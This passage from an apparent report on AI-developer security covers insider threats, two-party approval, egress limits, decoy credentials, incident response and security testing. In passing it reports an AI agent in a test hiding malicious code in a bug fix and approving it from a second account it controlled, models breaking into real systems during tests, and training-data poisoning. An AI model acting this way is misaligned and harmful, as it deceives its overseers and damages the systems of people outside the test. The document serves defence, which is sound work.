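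Colleagues who help an insider are probably more often doing a favour than conspiring. A former intern scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China, apparently without knowing about the theft. Reuters reported in 2013 that Edward Snowden, then a contractor at the US National Security Agency, had persuaded perhaps 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins. Snowden denied this. After his disclosures, the agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Such a rule fails if people lend each other credentials or approve whatever a friend or senior colleague asks for.

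Approvers can also stop paying attention. If staff make 20 requests each working day, or about 5,000 a year, and one malicious request comes every ten years, approvers will see about 50,000 honest requests for each malicious one. Anthropic found this problem in a related setting, where employees review commands before its coding agent runs them. The review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks employees probably become less careful because almost nothing they review is malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without their approval.

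The best way to keep approvers attentive is to send them fewer requests. If researchers can run common experiments on the weights without being able to copy them, they need approval only for unusual work. Each request should state which files it covers, how long access will last and where the data will go, since an approver can't check a reason like "needed for research". The security team can also send an occasional fake request that an attentive approver would refuse. If approvers accept most of the fakes, the second approval is delaying work without adding much security.

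An attacker who controls both accounts doesn't need anyone else's consent, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. An AI agent did something similar in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to ai.rud.is, the agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. The system therefore has to confirm that two different people, each with their own registered device and hardware key, have agreed.

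Even then, one administrator may be able to reset both people's credentials. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, a guide to this feature in the company's data storage service, describes a good defence. Several people must approve any request to reset an approver's password, turn off their second sign-in factor or change their email address. Snowflake also blocks administrators from deleting an approver, and a single refusal ends a request. These rules would stop an attacker with one administrator's account from quietly replacing the approvers. They also make it slower to help an approver who has lost their phone, so a company needs enough approvers to manage without one.

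Approval can also fail when the approver makes no mistake. An attacker who has compromised a researcher's laptop can wait until she makes a legitimate request, then use the access she receives. Approval should therefore give access to the weights only on a machine inside the protected network, which she controls remotely. The attacker may still be able to misuse the weights on that machine, but would have to get them out of the network to steal them.

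### How an egress limit slows down a copy

Model weights are unusually large for secrets. The time needed to copy them is the file size divided by the speed at which data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes a hundred times as long.

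| Limit on outgoing data | Two bytes per parameter (2 TB) | Half a byte per parameter (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

The second column is included because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Developers often round a model's parameters so that each takes half a byte, which makes the model cheaper to run and only somewhat worse. A thief who can run programs next to the weights could round them the same way before sending them. A developer should therefore plan around the shorter times.

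At 10 Mbit/s, a thief can send 4.5 gigabytes in an hour, less than 0.25% of the full file. If the stolen session expires after an hour, the thief has to regain access more than 400 times to finish, and each attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. Combining an egress limit with frequent re-authentication is therefore much more effective than using either alone.

The limit only helps if the developer discovers the theft before the copying finishes. At 10 Mbit/s, the full file takes a little over 14 days to copy, which is the median time intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases, but the smaller copy takes much less. The limit would have to be about 0.4 Mbit/s for the smaller copy to take 122 days, the median for espionage. An alarm on the total data sent out would allow a higher limit, because it could go off long before the copying finished.

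Engineers also have to apply the limit to the whole protected network. If each of 100 servers can send 10 Mbit/s, together they can send 1 Gbit/s, and the theft again takes only 4.4 hours. An administrator may be able to raise a software-only limit, so raising it should require two people. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware limits, which are harder to change from a stolen account.

How low the limit can be depends on the amount of legitimate traffic. Suppose a cluster sends customers two million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 64 Mbit/s, so a limit of 10 Mbit/s would cut off most customers. Such a limit is much easier to apply to systems that store weights, which need to send out little data, than to those that answer customers. For the latter, the developer can send all replies through one controlled route and block every other outgoing connection. It also has to check for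 replies that don't look like a model's normal output, since a thief might hide data in them.

When Anthropic introduced its egress limits in 2025, it called them preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Setting a limit had already helped by forcing Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems. It added that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

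None of this limits someone who can physically remove a disk, so the dispute over staff at cloud companies also matters here. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, protection against insiders, and separation from other customers' systems, but it relies on the partners to apply them.

### What can leave in seconds, or never leaves

Most other secrets are small enough to pass through any practical bandwidth limit. At 10 Mbit/s, sending an API key takes a tiny fraction of a second. The 500,000 lines of Claude Code that Anthropic exposed in March 2026 would take about 16 seconds, if the average line has 40 characters. If each transcript is 20 kilobytes, a thief could send 10,000 of them, Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack, in under three minutes. Someone can also memorise a training method and leave without taking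 a file. To protect these secrets, a developer has to restrict who can read them and revoke any credential that may have leaked.

An attacker may have no reason to take the weights. Somebody with an employee's account could ask an unreleased model to find flaws in other companies' software and take only the answers. The developer can limit this with the same per-project access and daily allowances it uses for vendors. Most staff can have tight allowances on models without safeguards, because few people need those models for long.

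An egress limit also doesn't stop tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It describes a fictional attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company. The officers study the company's filters for bad training data, then publish material online that will pass through them. The company collects this material itself and trains its next coding model on it. The model then writes subtly insecure code for American organisations.

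The attackers in this story use the stolen accounts only to read the filtering code, so neither a limit on outgoing data nor two-party approval for the weights would have stopped them. The scenario is speculative, but smaller attacks of this type are already possible. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and then got past the safety measures of its R1 model.

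A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its data filters secret and requiring a second person to approve changes to filters, training data and training code. It should also keep signed records of which data went into each model, stored where the people who run the training can't edit them. If the developer later finds that an account was hostile, it can use these records to work out which models the account might have affected. The developer still needs to test the models themselves, because poisoned data from the public internet can get in without passing through any employee's account.

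### What developers have published

Of the three largest developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed list of controls. In 2025 it described more than 100 new security controls in general terms and highlighted four: egress limits, two-party approval, approved software, and stricter review of code changes. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls for weights. Besides those described above, they include hardware keys, device authorisation, network-location rules, restrictions on where anyone can store the weights, and central monitoring. The August report lists the same ten, according to ai.rud.is.

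The main visible difference is in the redactions. In February Anthropic marked one redaction in the list, on two-party approval. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, without revealing which six. Anthropic may have found more gaps, or it may only have described existing ones more fully in the private version. Either way, the ten controls may not all apply everywhere. In 2025 Anthropic also said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. Neither the 2025 report nor the February list gives the egress limit or the number of people who can request the weights, so an outsider can't repeat the arithmetic above for a real Claude model.

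OpenAI has published less about how it protects model weights. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lists general measures for its more dangerous models, including separated networks, least privilege and zero-trust principles. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started to block all outgoing connections from sensitive systems unless someone explicitly approved them, and that it kept some of its technology on offline computers.

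Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has concentrated on models that might act as intruders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company keeps models in closed test environments during research and monitors them more closely once staff begin to use them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Cutting off the internet also makes theft harder, since a human intruder on the training network cannot directly send out the weights.

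In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind names a RAND security level for each dangerous ability instead of listing controls. It recommends SL2 for a model that could substantially help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for one that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Readers can tell which attackers Google DeepMind thinks the industry should be able to stop, but not how Google protects its own weights. Anthropic describes its measures, but readers have to work out which RAND level those would reach.

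### What these limits cost, and where to spend the effort

Suppose 50 researchers each need approval twice a week and wait 20 minutes each time. Together they lose about 33 hours a week, nearly as much as one researcher works. That delay is reasonable to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If each researcher needed approval ten times a day, they would each lose more than three hours a day and would soon look for a way around the rule, as LiteLLM's developers did when they wanted to fix bugs faster.

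Monitoring models can burden a developer more than restricting people does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the new safeguards are affecting how fast the company develops models.

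The loss of openness is harder to measure. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI staff working on one secret model had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Such rules protect methods that someone could learn from an overheard conversation. They also keep researchers from learning that another team has already tried an idea or found a fault. This affects safety researchers more than most, because they often need to examine models they didn't build. A developer can avoid some of this harm by restricting the weights much more tightly than experimental results, and by giving its safety staff a standing right to ask for access, with a quick answer and a reason for any refusal.

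A more general objection is that a security team that suspects everybody will have too little time for the people and systems that matter most. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, too few to examine everyone's requests by hand. Building a full zero-trust system also takes years, and a company can spend those years on its policy engine without fixing a help desk that resets passkeys for any convincing caller.

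Most of these checks don't need human attention, so the objection applies only to the rest. Once a company has built the checks, a computer can review the devices and permissions of 5,000 accounts as easily as 50. People are needed to approve access, investigate odd requests and test whether the limits work, and they should do this mainly for the accounts that can reach the weights or change who can reach them. In the earlier example, that was 150 accounts out of 5,000. A small developer can begin by listing its own accounts of this kind, which takes a few weeks and no new software, and then removing that access from everyone who doesn't need it.

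## Detecting a hostile account and cutting it off

Access rules and egress limits slow an intruder, but that helps only if somebody notices in time. Misuse of a stolen account is hard to notice because the account has permission for most of what the thief does. In a 2026 alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that sessions created with OAuth tokens stolen from a supplier look like normal ones.

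### Ordinary actions in unusual combinations

An honest researcher might sign in from a hotel, open 400 documents or send a large file to a storage service her team has never used. Suppose 1% of honest sessions come from a new network, 0.5% involve opening unusually many documents and 0.2% involve sending data to a new destination. In a company with 100,000 sessions a day, separate alarms for these would go off about 1,700 times a day. If the three were independent, all of them would occur together in only one honest session in ten million, or about once every 100 days. They aren't fully independent, since people travelling to a conference often share large files from their hotel, but the combination is still much rarer than any one of them.

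The timing of account changes also matters. The Canadian alert's warning signs include new sign-in devices suddenly appearing on privileged accounts and administrator changes at unusual times. A help-desk reset or a new API key is routine on its own, but a reset, a new passkey and a new API key within 20 minutes, followed by a large download, warrant a phone call.

### Choosing logs and setting baselines

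To see such a sequence, the developer needs to log

- sign-ins, with the device and network address,
- new passkeys, API keys, OAuth grants and permissions,
- reads of sensitive files and databases,
- each key's use of each model, and
- transfers out of the company's network.

Copies of logs should go immediately to storage that ordinary administrators can't edit, because intruders delete evidence. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an April 2025 intrusion in which the attacker deleted the records of the automated jobs they had run.

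Investigators can also look in the wrong part of a log. In autumn 2023 an attacker used a machine identity in Okta's customer support system to reach files belonging to 134 customers. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) explains why Okta missed the downloads for 14 days during its investigation. Opening a file from a support case created one type of log entry, but the attacker had gone straight to the list of files, which created another. Okta found those entries only after a customer, BeyondTrust, supplied an IP address that the attacker had used. It then discovered that records of the attacker's last few hours of activity were missing, because some logs had arrived late. A developer can check for both problems by having a tester fetch a sensitive file by every available route, then seeing which entries appear and how soon.

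A baseline is a record of normal behaviour that software compares with each new session. It should cover roles as well as individuals, so that a new employee with no history can be compared with colleagues in the same role. Machine identities are the easiest to judge. If a build server contacts the same 12 addresses every night, contact with any other address needs an explanation. Researchers are the hardest to judge because their work changes with every project.

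If an intruder is already inside while the company measures normal behaviour, the baseline will include the intruder's activity. The company should therefore investigate the most extreme accounts before accepting the baseline. Daily upload totals also miss slow thefts like Linwei Ding's. Monthly totals help, but the destination of his uploads would have been a better clue.

### Decoys that nobody should use

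A decoy credential looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Grafana Labs had planted fake Amazon keys among the secrets in its code repositories. In April 2025, an attacker copied the secrets and ran a tool called TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. The test triggered an alert, and staff contained the intrusion within minutes. Many thieves test keys this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who checked every credential they found before using or selling it.

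Grafana Labs used one set of decoy keys for the whole organisation and another for each repository, so that an alert would show where the thief had been. A decoy key doesn't reveal which account the thief used, so investigators still need to know who read the secrets in that repository. The key needs an ordinary name. The developer should also run tools like TruffleHog on its own decoys, because TruffleHog recognises some free ones without testing them. Decoys in public code are less useful because harmless automated scanners keep setting them off.

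*From Lure to Alert* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes a trial of 50 decoy emails hidden in staff mailboxes. In three months they produced two harmless alerts and one real one, which involved an employee who was leaving the company. The real alert came two days after the departure process began, and the investigation started within an hour. In a second trial, the decoys missed an attacker who searched only for "invoice" and "wire", because the team had stopped using those words as bait to reduce noise.

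Patten (2025) proposes decoy session cookies, the small browser files that hold session tokens. The decoys could reveal a thief who copies sessions from a laptop but never touches a stored key.

Every alert needs a named person on duty who has to investigate it, and a deputy who gets it if the first person doesn't respond within a few minutes. Grafana Labs automatically escalates unanswered alerts to its security managers. Reports from outsiders also need someone assigned to investigate them. 1Password, an Okta customer, reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and Okta at first suspected that 1Password had a malware or phishing problem.

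### Why most alarms are false

Take a company with 100,000 sessions a day, one of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. On an average day it raises 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones (99,999 × 0.001). The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the security team spends 25 working hours a day finding at most one intruder. After a few weeks of this, people start closing alarms without reading them, much as METR's staff had learned to ignore odd errors before its API key was stolen in March.

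If the detector wrongly flags only 0.001% of honest sessions, it raises about one false alarm a day, and half of its alarms are real. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would help far less, since it would catch only one more hostile session every 100 days.

One hostile session a day is also a lot. The table adds a company that has one a month and compares both detectors with a set of decoys. It assumes that the decoys catch only half of the hostile sessions and that staff touch a decoy by accident twice a month.

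| Method | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real, with one hostile session a day | Share that are real, with one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 0.1% false alarms | 3,000 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Detector, 0.001% false alarms | 30 | 50% | 3% |
| Decoys | 2 | 88% | 20% |

The decoys do better even though they miss half of the attackers. They raise false alarms only when staff stumble on them, while a detector can wrongly flag any of the month's three million honest sessions. O'Donnell's result of one real alert in three is in the same range, although three alerts are too few to give a reliable rate. A thief who knows exactly what to take may never touch a decoy, so a month without alerts is weak evidence that nobody is inside.

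A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if each alarm takes little time to handle. The system can ask the user for their passkey again instead of calling an analyst. About 100 honest people a day then lose a few seconds each, and a thief who has only copied a session token can't continue. A dishonest employee will pass this check, so analysts still need to look at accounts that repeatedly trigger the alarm.

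### How fast the response has to be

Anthropic describes how criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. In another case, attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Mandiant, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, set up a group of AI agents there and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. The credentials belonged to third parties, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under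 Six Hours* (2026). Okta's network restriction, which stopped the Drift attackers, wouldn't block this traffic if the victim was an approved supplier.

Most attacks are probably slower. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and Google hasn't yet seen fully autonomous attacks in real use. But a developer with unreleased models should expect to attract capable attackers, so three hours is a sensible time to plan for.

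If an alarm goes off 30 minutes after a theft and staff take 10 minutes to pick it up, 20 to decide what to do and 15 to cut off the account, the thief has had 75 minutes. If the alarm goes off at eleven at night and nobody picks it up until nine in the morning, the thief has had more than ten hours. Anthropic's 90-minute containment in April would have been fast enough by this standard if the 90 minutes had started at the theft instead of the tip-off.

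The developer therefore needs someone on duty at night who can suspend any account, including an executive's, without asking permission. When an alarm is as reliable as one from a decoy and the logs identify the account, the system can suspend the account automatically. An engineer might lose an hour's work to a mistaken suspension, which is acceptable twice a month. Accounts that keep customer services running should be exempt from automatic suspension, because an attacker could set off decoys to cause an outage.

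### What a password reset leaves behind

Changing the password may not stop a thief who already has an open session. Some services end every session after a reset, but API keys and OAuth grants often keep working.

Attackers also prepare for resets. Anthropic found criminals creating new keys and forged sessions so their operation "outlives rotation". In another scheme, malware stayed on the victim's computer after a reset and sent each new session to the attacker.

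| What the thief may still have | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| An open session | Revoke all of the account's sessions |
| Access through a connected application | Revoke the OAuth grant |
| An API key the thief created | Delete every key created since the theft |
| A passkey or device the thief registered | Remove it, and check the others with the employee in person |
| Malicious software on the laptop | Isolate the laptop, then wipe it |

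A sensible order of response is:

1. Suspend the account and revoke its sessions, tokens, keys and OAuth grants as well as its password. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires. The team has to block the account separately on those services.
2. Disconnect suspect machines from the network before the employee signs in again, so that malicious software can't send out the new session.
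3. Preserve evidence. Switching a computer off erases its working memory, so the team should copy the memory and the disk before wiping anything, and save logs that would otherwise expire.
4. Replace every secret that the account or machine could reach, from a clean computer, starting with those that give the most access.
5. Warn customers, suppliers and other partners whose data or credentials the thief may have.

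With enough people, several of these steps can happen at once. The warnings in particular shouldn't wait for the fourth step, which may take days.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, did not complete the fourth step after the Okta attacker took some of its credentials. Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* reports that it failed to replace one token and the credentials for three machine accounts, which an attacker used in November to reach internal documentation. The Stack adds that Cloudflare had wrongly believed nobody was using these four credentials. Cloudflare then replaced 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems.

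Revoking a credential immediately can sometimes do more harm than a short delay. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malicious code infected two employees' devices in the same campaign that hit Grafana Labs in May. OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, revoked sessions, replaced credentials and temporarily restricted the release of new code. The two employees had access to code repositories that held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. Revoking the Mac certificate at once could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine apps, so OpenAI arranged for Apple's approval process to reject new software signed with it and gave users 30 days to update. It planned to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. The delay was reasonable because OpenAI had already blocked the most likely way of misusing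 the certificate.

Okta's warnings came too late for some customers. The attacker used stolen session tokens to take over sessions at five of them, including Cloudflare, which detected the attacker more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. A useful warning includes the times, the accounts and any network addresses the attacker used, since one address supplied by BeyondTrust was enough to restart Okta's investigation. The warning should go by phone or another separate channel if the intruder might be reading the company's email.

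### METR's shutdown in May 2026

In early May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems. They tried passwords leaked from other sites, attempted to obtain OAuth tokens, scanned newly launched services and sent phishing messages to staff.

METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out whether the attackers had got in and how far the attack had gone. Even if the attackers had already controlled an employee's account, they could no longer have used it to open the most valuable files.

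METR also didn't know that a bug in its website for viewing test records could expose unpublished results. The site let visitors query a database that was meant to hold only results from public models, but also contained some sensitive data by mistake. The attackers had tried this query tool in passing before METR learned of the campaign, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any private data.

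The tool went offline in the initial shutdown, but METR restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool down again and paid a reward. The attackers hadn't returned to the tool. A shutdown gives a company time to inspect its services, so each one should pass a test before it goes back online. For this tool, the test would have been to request private data from outside.

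METR has not said how much the shutdown cost. As a rough illustration, if 50 people each lost a day and a half of work worth $800 a day, the cost would be $60,000, plus the inconvenience to anyone who relied on the public services. That is a reasonable price for an organisation that depends on AI companies trusting it with unreleased models, but too high to pay after every tip-off. Larger developers also can't switch off services that millions of customers use.

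METR has since moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so it should be able to shut down fewer systems if there is another incident. It has also hired a security lead and now monitors its API keys for unusual use.

### Monitoring staff fairly

The records that reveal a thief also show when employees start work, which projects they look at and whether they were online at midnight. Most of the useful signals are about what an account did on company systems, such as which files it opened and how much data it sent where. A developer can collect these without recording keystrokes, taking pictures through laptop cameras or reading private messages. It can monitor most closely the accounts that can reach model weights or change who has access to them, and delete most other staff's records after a few months.

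Blocking a risky action can be less intrusive than watching for it. The password stolen in the Okta case probably leaked through a personal Google account that an employee had opened in the browser of a work laptop. Okta then blocked personal Google profiles in that browser, so it has less reason to monitor what staff do in them.

Laws vary, but monitoring staff secretly is a common legal problem. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his personal messages on a work account. It found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether he had been told about the monitoring in advance, or whether something less intrusive would have been enough.

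Grafana Labs notes that secret decoys are better at catching insiders but produce more false alarms, while announcing them may tip off an attacker. The company told its staff about the decoys and recommends listing common names and locations in an internal guide. At an AI developer, that list would help an intruder with a valid login avoid the decoys. It is better to tell staff that decoys exist and what happens when somebody touches one, but keep the locations secret. The first response to an accidental alert should be a friendly question.

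Security analysts need watching too. They can look up a former partner, a union organiser or a colleague who has complained to a regulator, and a thief with an analyst's account can check whether anyone has noticed the theft. Analysts should therefore see only an account number and a role until they enter a case number, which reveals the name. To read messages, they should need approval from someone outside the security team, such as a privacy officer. In an emergency, they can suspend the account first and ask for approval to read messages afterwards, because suspending an account doesn't require reading anything.

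The system should also log every search the analysts make, in storage they can't edit, and someone outside their management chain should review a sample each month. The developer can use a decoy here too, by adding an invented employee with an interesting-looking file that no real investigation would have a reason to open. It can also tell its staff how many times analysts looked up a named person and how many of those searches led to a case. If analysts made 400 such searches in a year and opened three cases, employees would have good reason to ask about the rest.

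## Judging whether a developer's defences work

Board members, auditors, regulators and business partners have to judge a developer's security mostly from evidence that the developer selects. Some of that evidence would look the same whether or not the defences worked. The best evidence is a recent test in which outsiders start with a valid low-level account and try to reach something valuable.

### From a written policy to a live test

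Suppose a developer claims that contractors lose their access within a day of leaving. A written policy shows that management intends this and gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to, but it doesn't show that anyone follows the rule.

A SOC 2 report is stronger evidence. SOC 2 is a US auditing standard under which an accounting firm examines a company's controls. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. To test the contractor rule, a Type II auditor might pick 25 of the 300 contractors who left in the last six months and check when each lost access.

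An attacker may need only one working account, and that sample can easily miss several. If six of the 300 still have working accounts, a random sample of 25 has a 59% chance of including none of them.

The bigger limit is that the company decides which systems the auditor examines. A developer can have a Type II report with no failures for the service it sells, but no audit of the cluster where it trains its models. The report may also leave out cloud providers and other suppliers. A partner should therefore ask for the full report, which describes the scope and lists any failures the auditor found.

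Other certificates call for the same caution. Anthropic is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI work (Anthropic, 2026), but a well-managed company can still have a forgotten access key. Anthropic also requires vendors that handle its data to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications, which is useful but does not rule out careless hiring by those vendors.

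A configuration check compares the rule with the systems' actual settings. The auditor looks for names that appear on both the vendor's full list of leavers and the live list of accounts. A computer can check all 300 people in a few seconds.

Such a check could have caught one of Anthropic's longest known lapses. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from logging what they would have flagged, so the lapse didn't show up in the logs.

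A control's effectiveness also depends on how much activity it covers. Anthropic monitors its internal AI use, but ai.rud.is reports that one monitor samples only 0.2% of some internal traffic. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in that traffic. If the sampling is random and someone makes ten harmful requests, there is about a 2% chance that the monitor examines any of them.

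A live test can find faults that configuration checks miss, because the checks cover only faults that somebody thought to look for, while the testers look for any route that works.

### A test that starts with a valid account

In what security firms call an assumed-breach test, the developer hires an outside team and gives it the accounts and laptops of two ordinary users, such as a labelling contractor and a junior engineer. The testers get no extra permissions. Starting inside saves them weeks of phishing and lets them test the internal controls even if the login is too strong for them to break.

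The testers' main goal is to read a harmless file that the developer has placed beside the model weights. The file contains a random string, which testers can quote to prove, without touching the weights, that they could have read them. A second goal is to get an answer from an unreleased model.

The two companies agree on the rules in writing:

- Only three people at the developer know about the test, because a security team that expects one will watch more closely than usual.
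- The testers may try to fool the help desk, but may not threaten or bribe staff, open customer data or disrupt services.
- They need separate consent from any vendor or cloud provider whose systems they attack, since the developer can't give permission on another company's behalf.
- If they find signs of a real intruder, they stop and call one of the three.

If staff catch the testers on the first day, the three record the time and let the test continue under supervision so that the inner controls are still tested.

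The table shows how a fictional test with the contractor's account might go.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The testers sign in |
| Tuesday 15:00 | They find a storage key in old project notes and use it to open internal code |
| Thursday 11:00 | They request the unreleased model by its exact name, and the server refuses |
| Saturday 10:00 | An analyst sees the key in use from an unfamiliar computer and raises the alarm |
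| Saturday 10:50 | The duty team suspends the account |
| Saturday 14:20 | The storage key stops working |

The time to detection was 91 hours, counted from Tuesday afternoon because until then the testers had done nothing an honest contractor wouldn't do. The furthest asset they reached was the internal code. The time to revocation was 4 hours and 20 minutes, counted from the alarm until the last stolen credential stopped working. A developer that counted only until it suspended the account could report 50 minutes, so readers should ask how a developer measured its time to revocation.

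The developer should decide before the test what counts as failure. Reasonable criteria are that

- the testers read the planted file or get an answer from the unreleased model,
- an asset they reach could leave the network before staff cut them off,
- any of their credentials still works an hour after the alarm, or
- staff can't work out afterwards what the testers opened.

The fictional developer protected its model but failed the second and third criteria. Its staff took about 95 hours to detect the testers and cut them off. Copying the compressed weights through a 10 Mbit/s limit takes about 111 hours, so staff would have interrupted that theft shortly before it finished. However, a thief can copy code in seconds. The developer should revoke the key, search its other notes for credentials and repeat the test.

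Real detection times can be much longer. The Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic about the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to thezvi, the review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended internet access.

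A single test in which the attackers fail is weak evidence that a developer's defences work. Even if three independent teams of similar skill all fail, the next such team could still have as much as a 63% chance of succeeding, because at that success rate three teams in a row would fail 5% of the time. The testers also need resources similar to those of the attackers the developer claims it can stop. A test by two people over three weeks can't show that a developer would stop a criminal group of ten working for months.

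Tests like this are practical. Since January 2025, EU law has required important banks to undergo realistic attacks on their live systems at least every three years. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans also included simulated insider attacks by outside teams. A board should ask for the results of those simulations.

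AI developers have no agreed standard for testing their defences, so their results are hard to compare. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-level security testing as the second most cost-effective priority, and audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both kinds of service. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

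### What law and codes require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains both a duty for developers to have defences and a duty to publish a description of them. California and New York rely mainly on publication, which does not in itself require a developer to have defences.

The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and others must show this another way. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their most advanced models. They must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They also promise to "protect against insider threats", with background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights. At least every six months, they must check who and what has permission to use those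 weights. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code's requirements for proving that defences work are weaker. It calls for frequent attack tests "as appropriate", and for independent security reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A developer that considers its own team good enough could therefore argue that it needs no outside review. The Code also leaves unclear whether a signatory could name insiders as a threat but exclude those with access to the weights, as Anthropic does in its own standard.

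California's SB 53 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", but the law sets no minimum level of security.

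The words "comply with" still create a limited duty to protect. A developer that promises two-party approval in its framework and then drops it has broken the law, but a breach is hard to prove if the developer promised only "suitable controls". The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and says it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith.

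An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, passed by the legislature, required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). But Delaney and colleagues describe the current text as substantially identical to SB 53, with no minimum standard. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | EU Code, for signatories | SB 53 and RAISE |
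|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect weights | Adequate protection, using the listed measures or equivalents | Keep the promises in the developer's own framework |
| Insiders | Background checks, training and limits on access | Describe the defences against internal parties |
| Third parties | Background checks on some contractors, and security requirements for evaluators | Describe how outsiders help assess catastrophic risk |
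| Duty to publish | Summaries, when needed to reduce risk | The framework, with redactions |
| What the regulator receives | A full report on each model | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use |

In California, a developer has to report a theft of weights only once it has caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. If a government secretly ran a stolen model, the developer might never have to report the theft. None of these rules does much about suppliers such as Mercor, which held no weights but did hold information that helped intruders.

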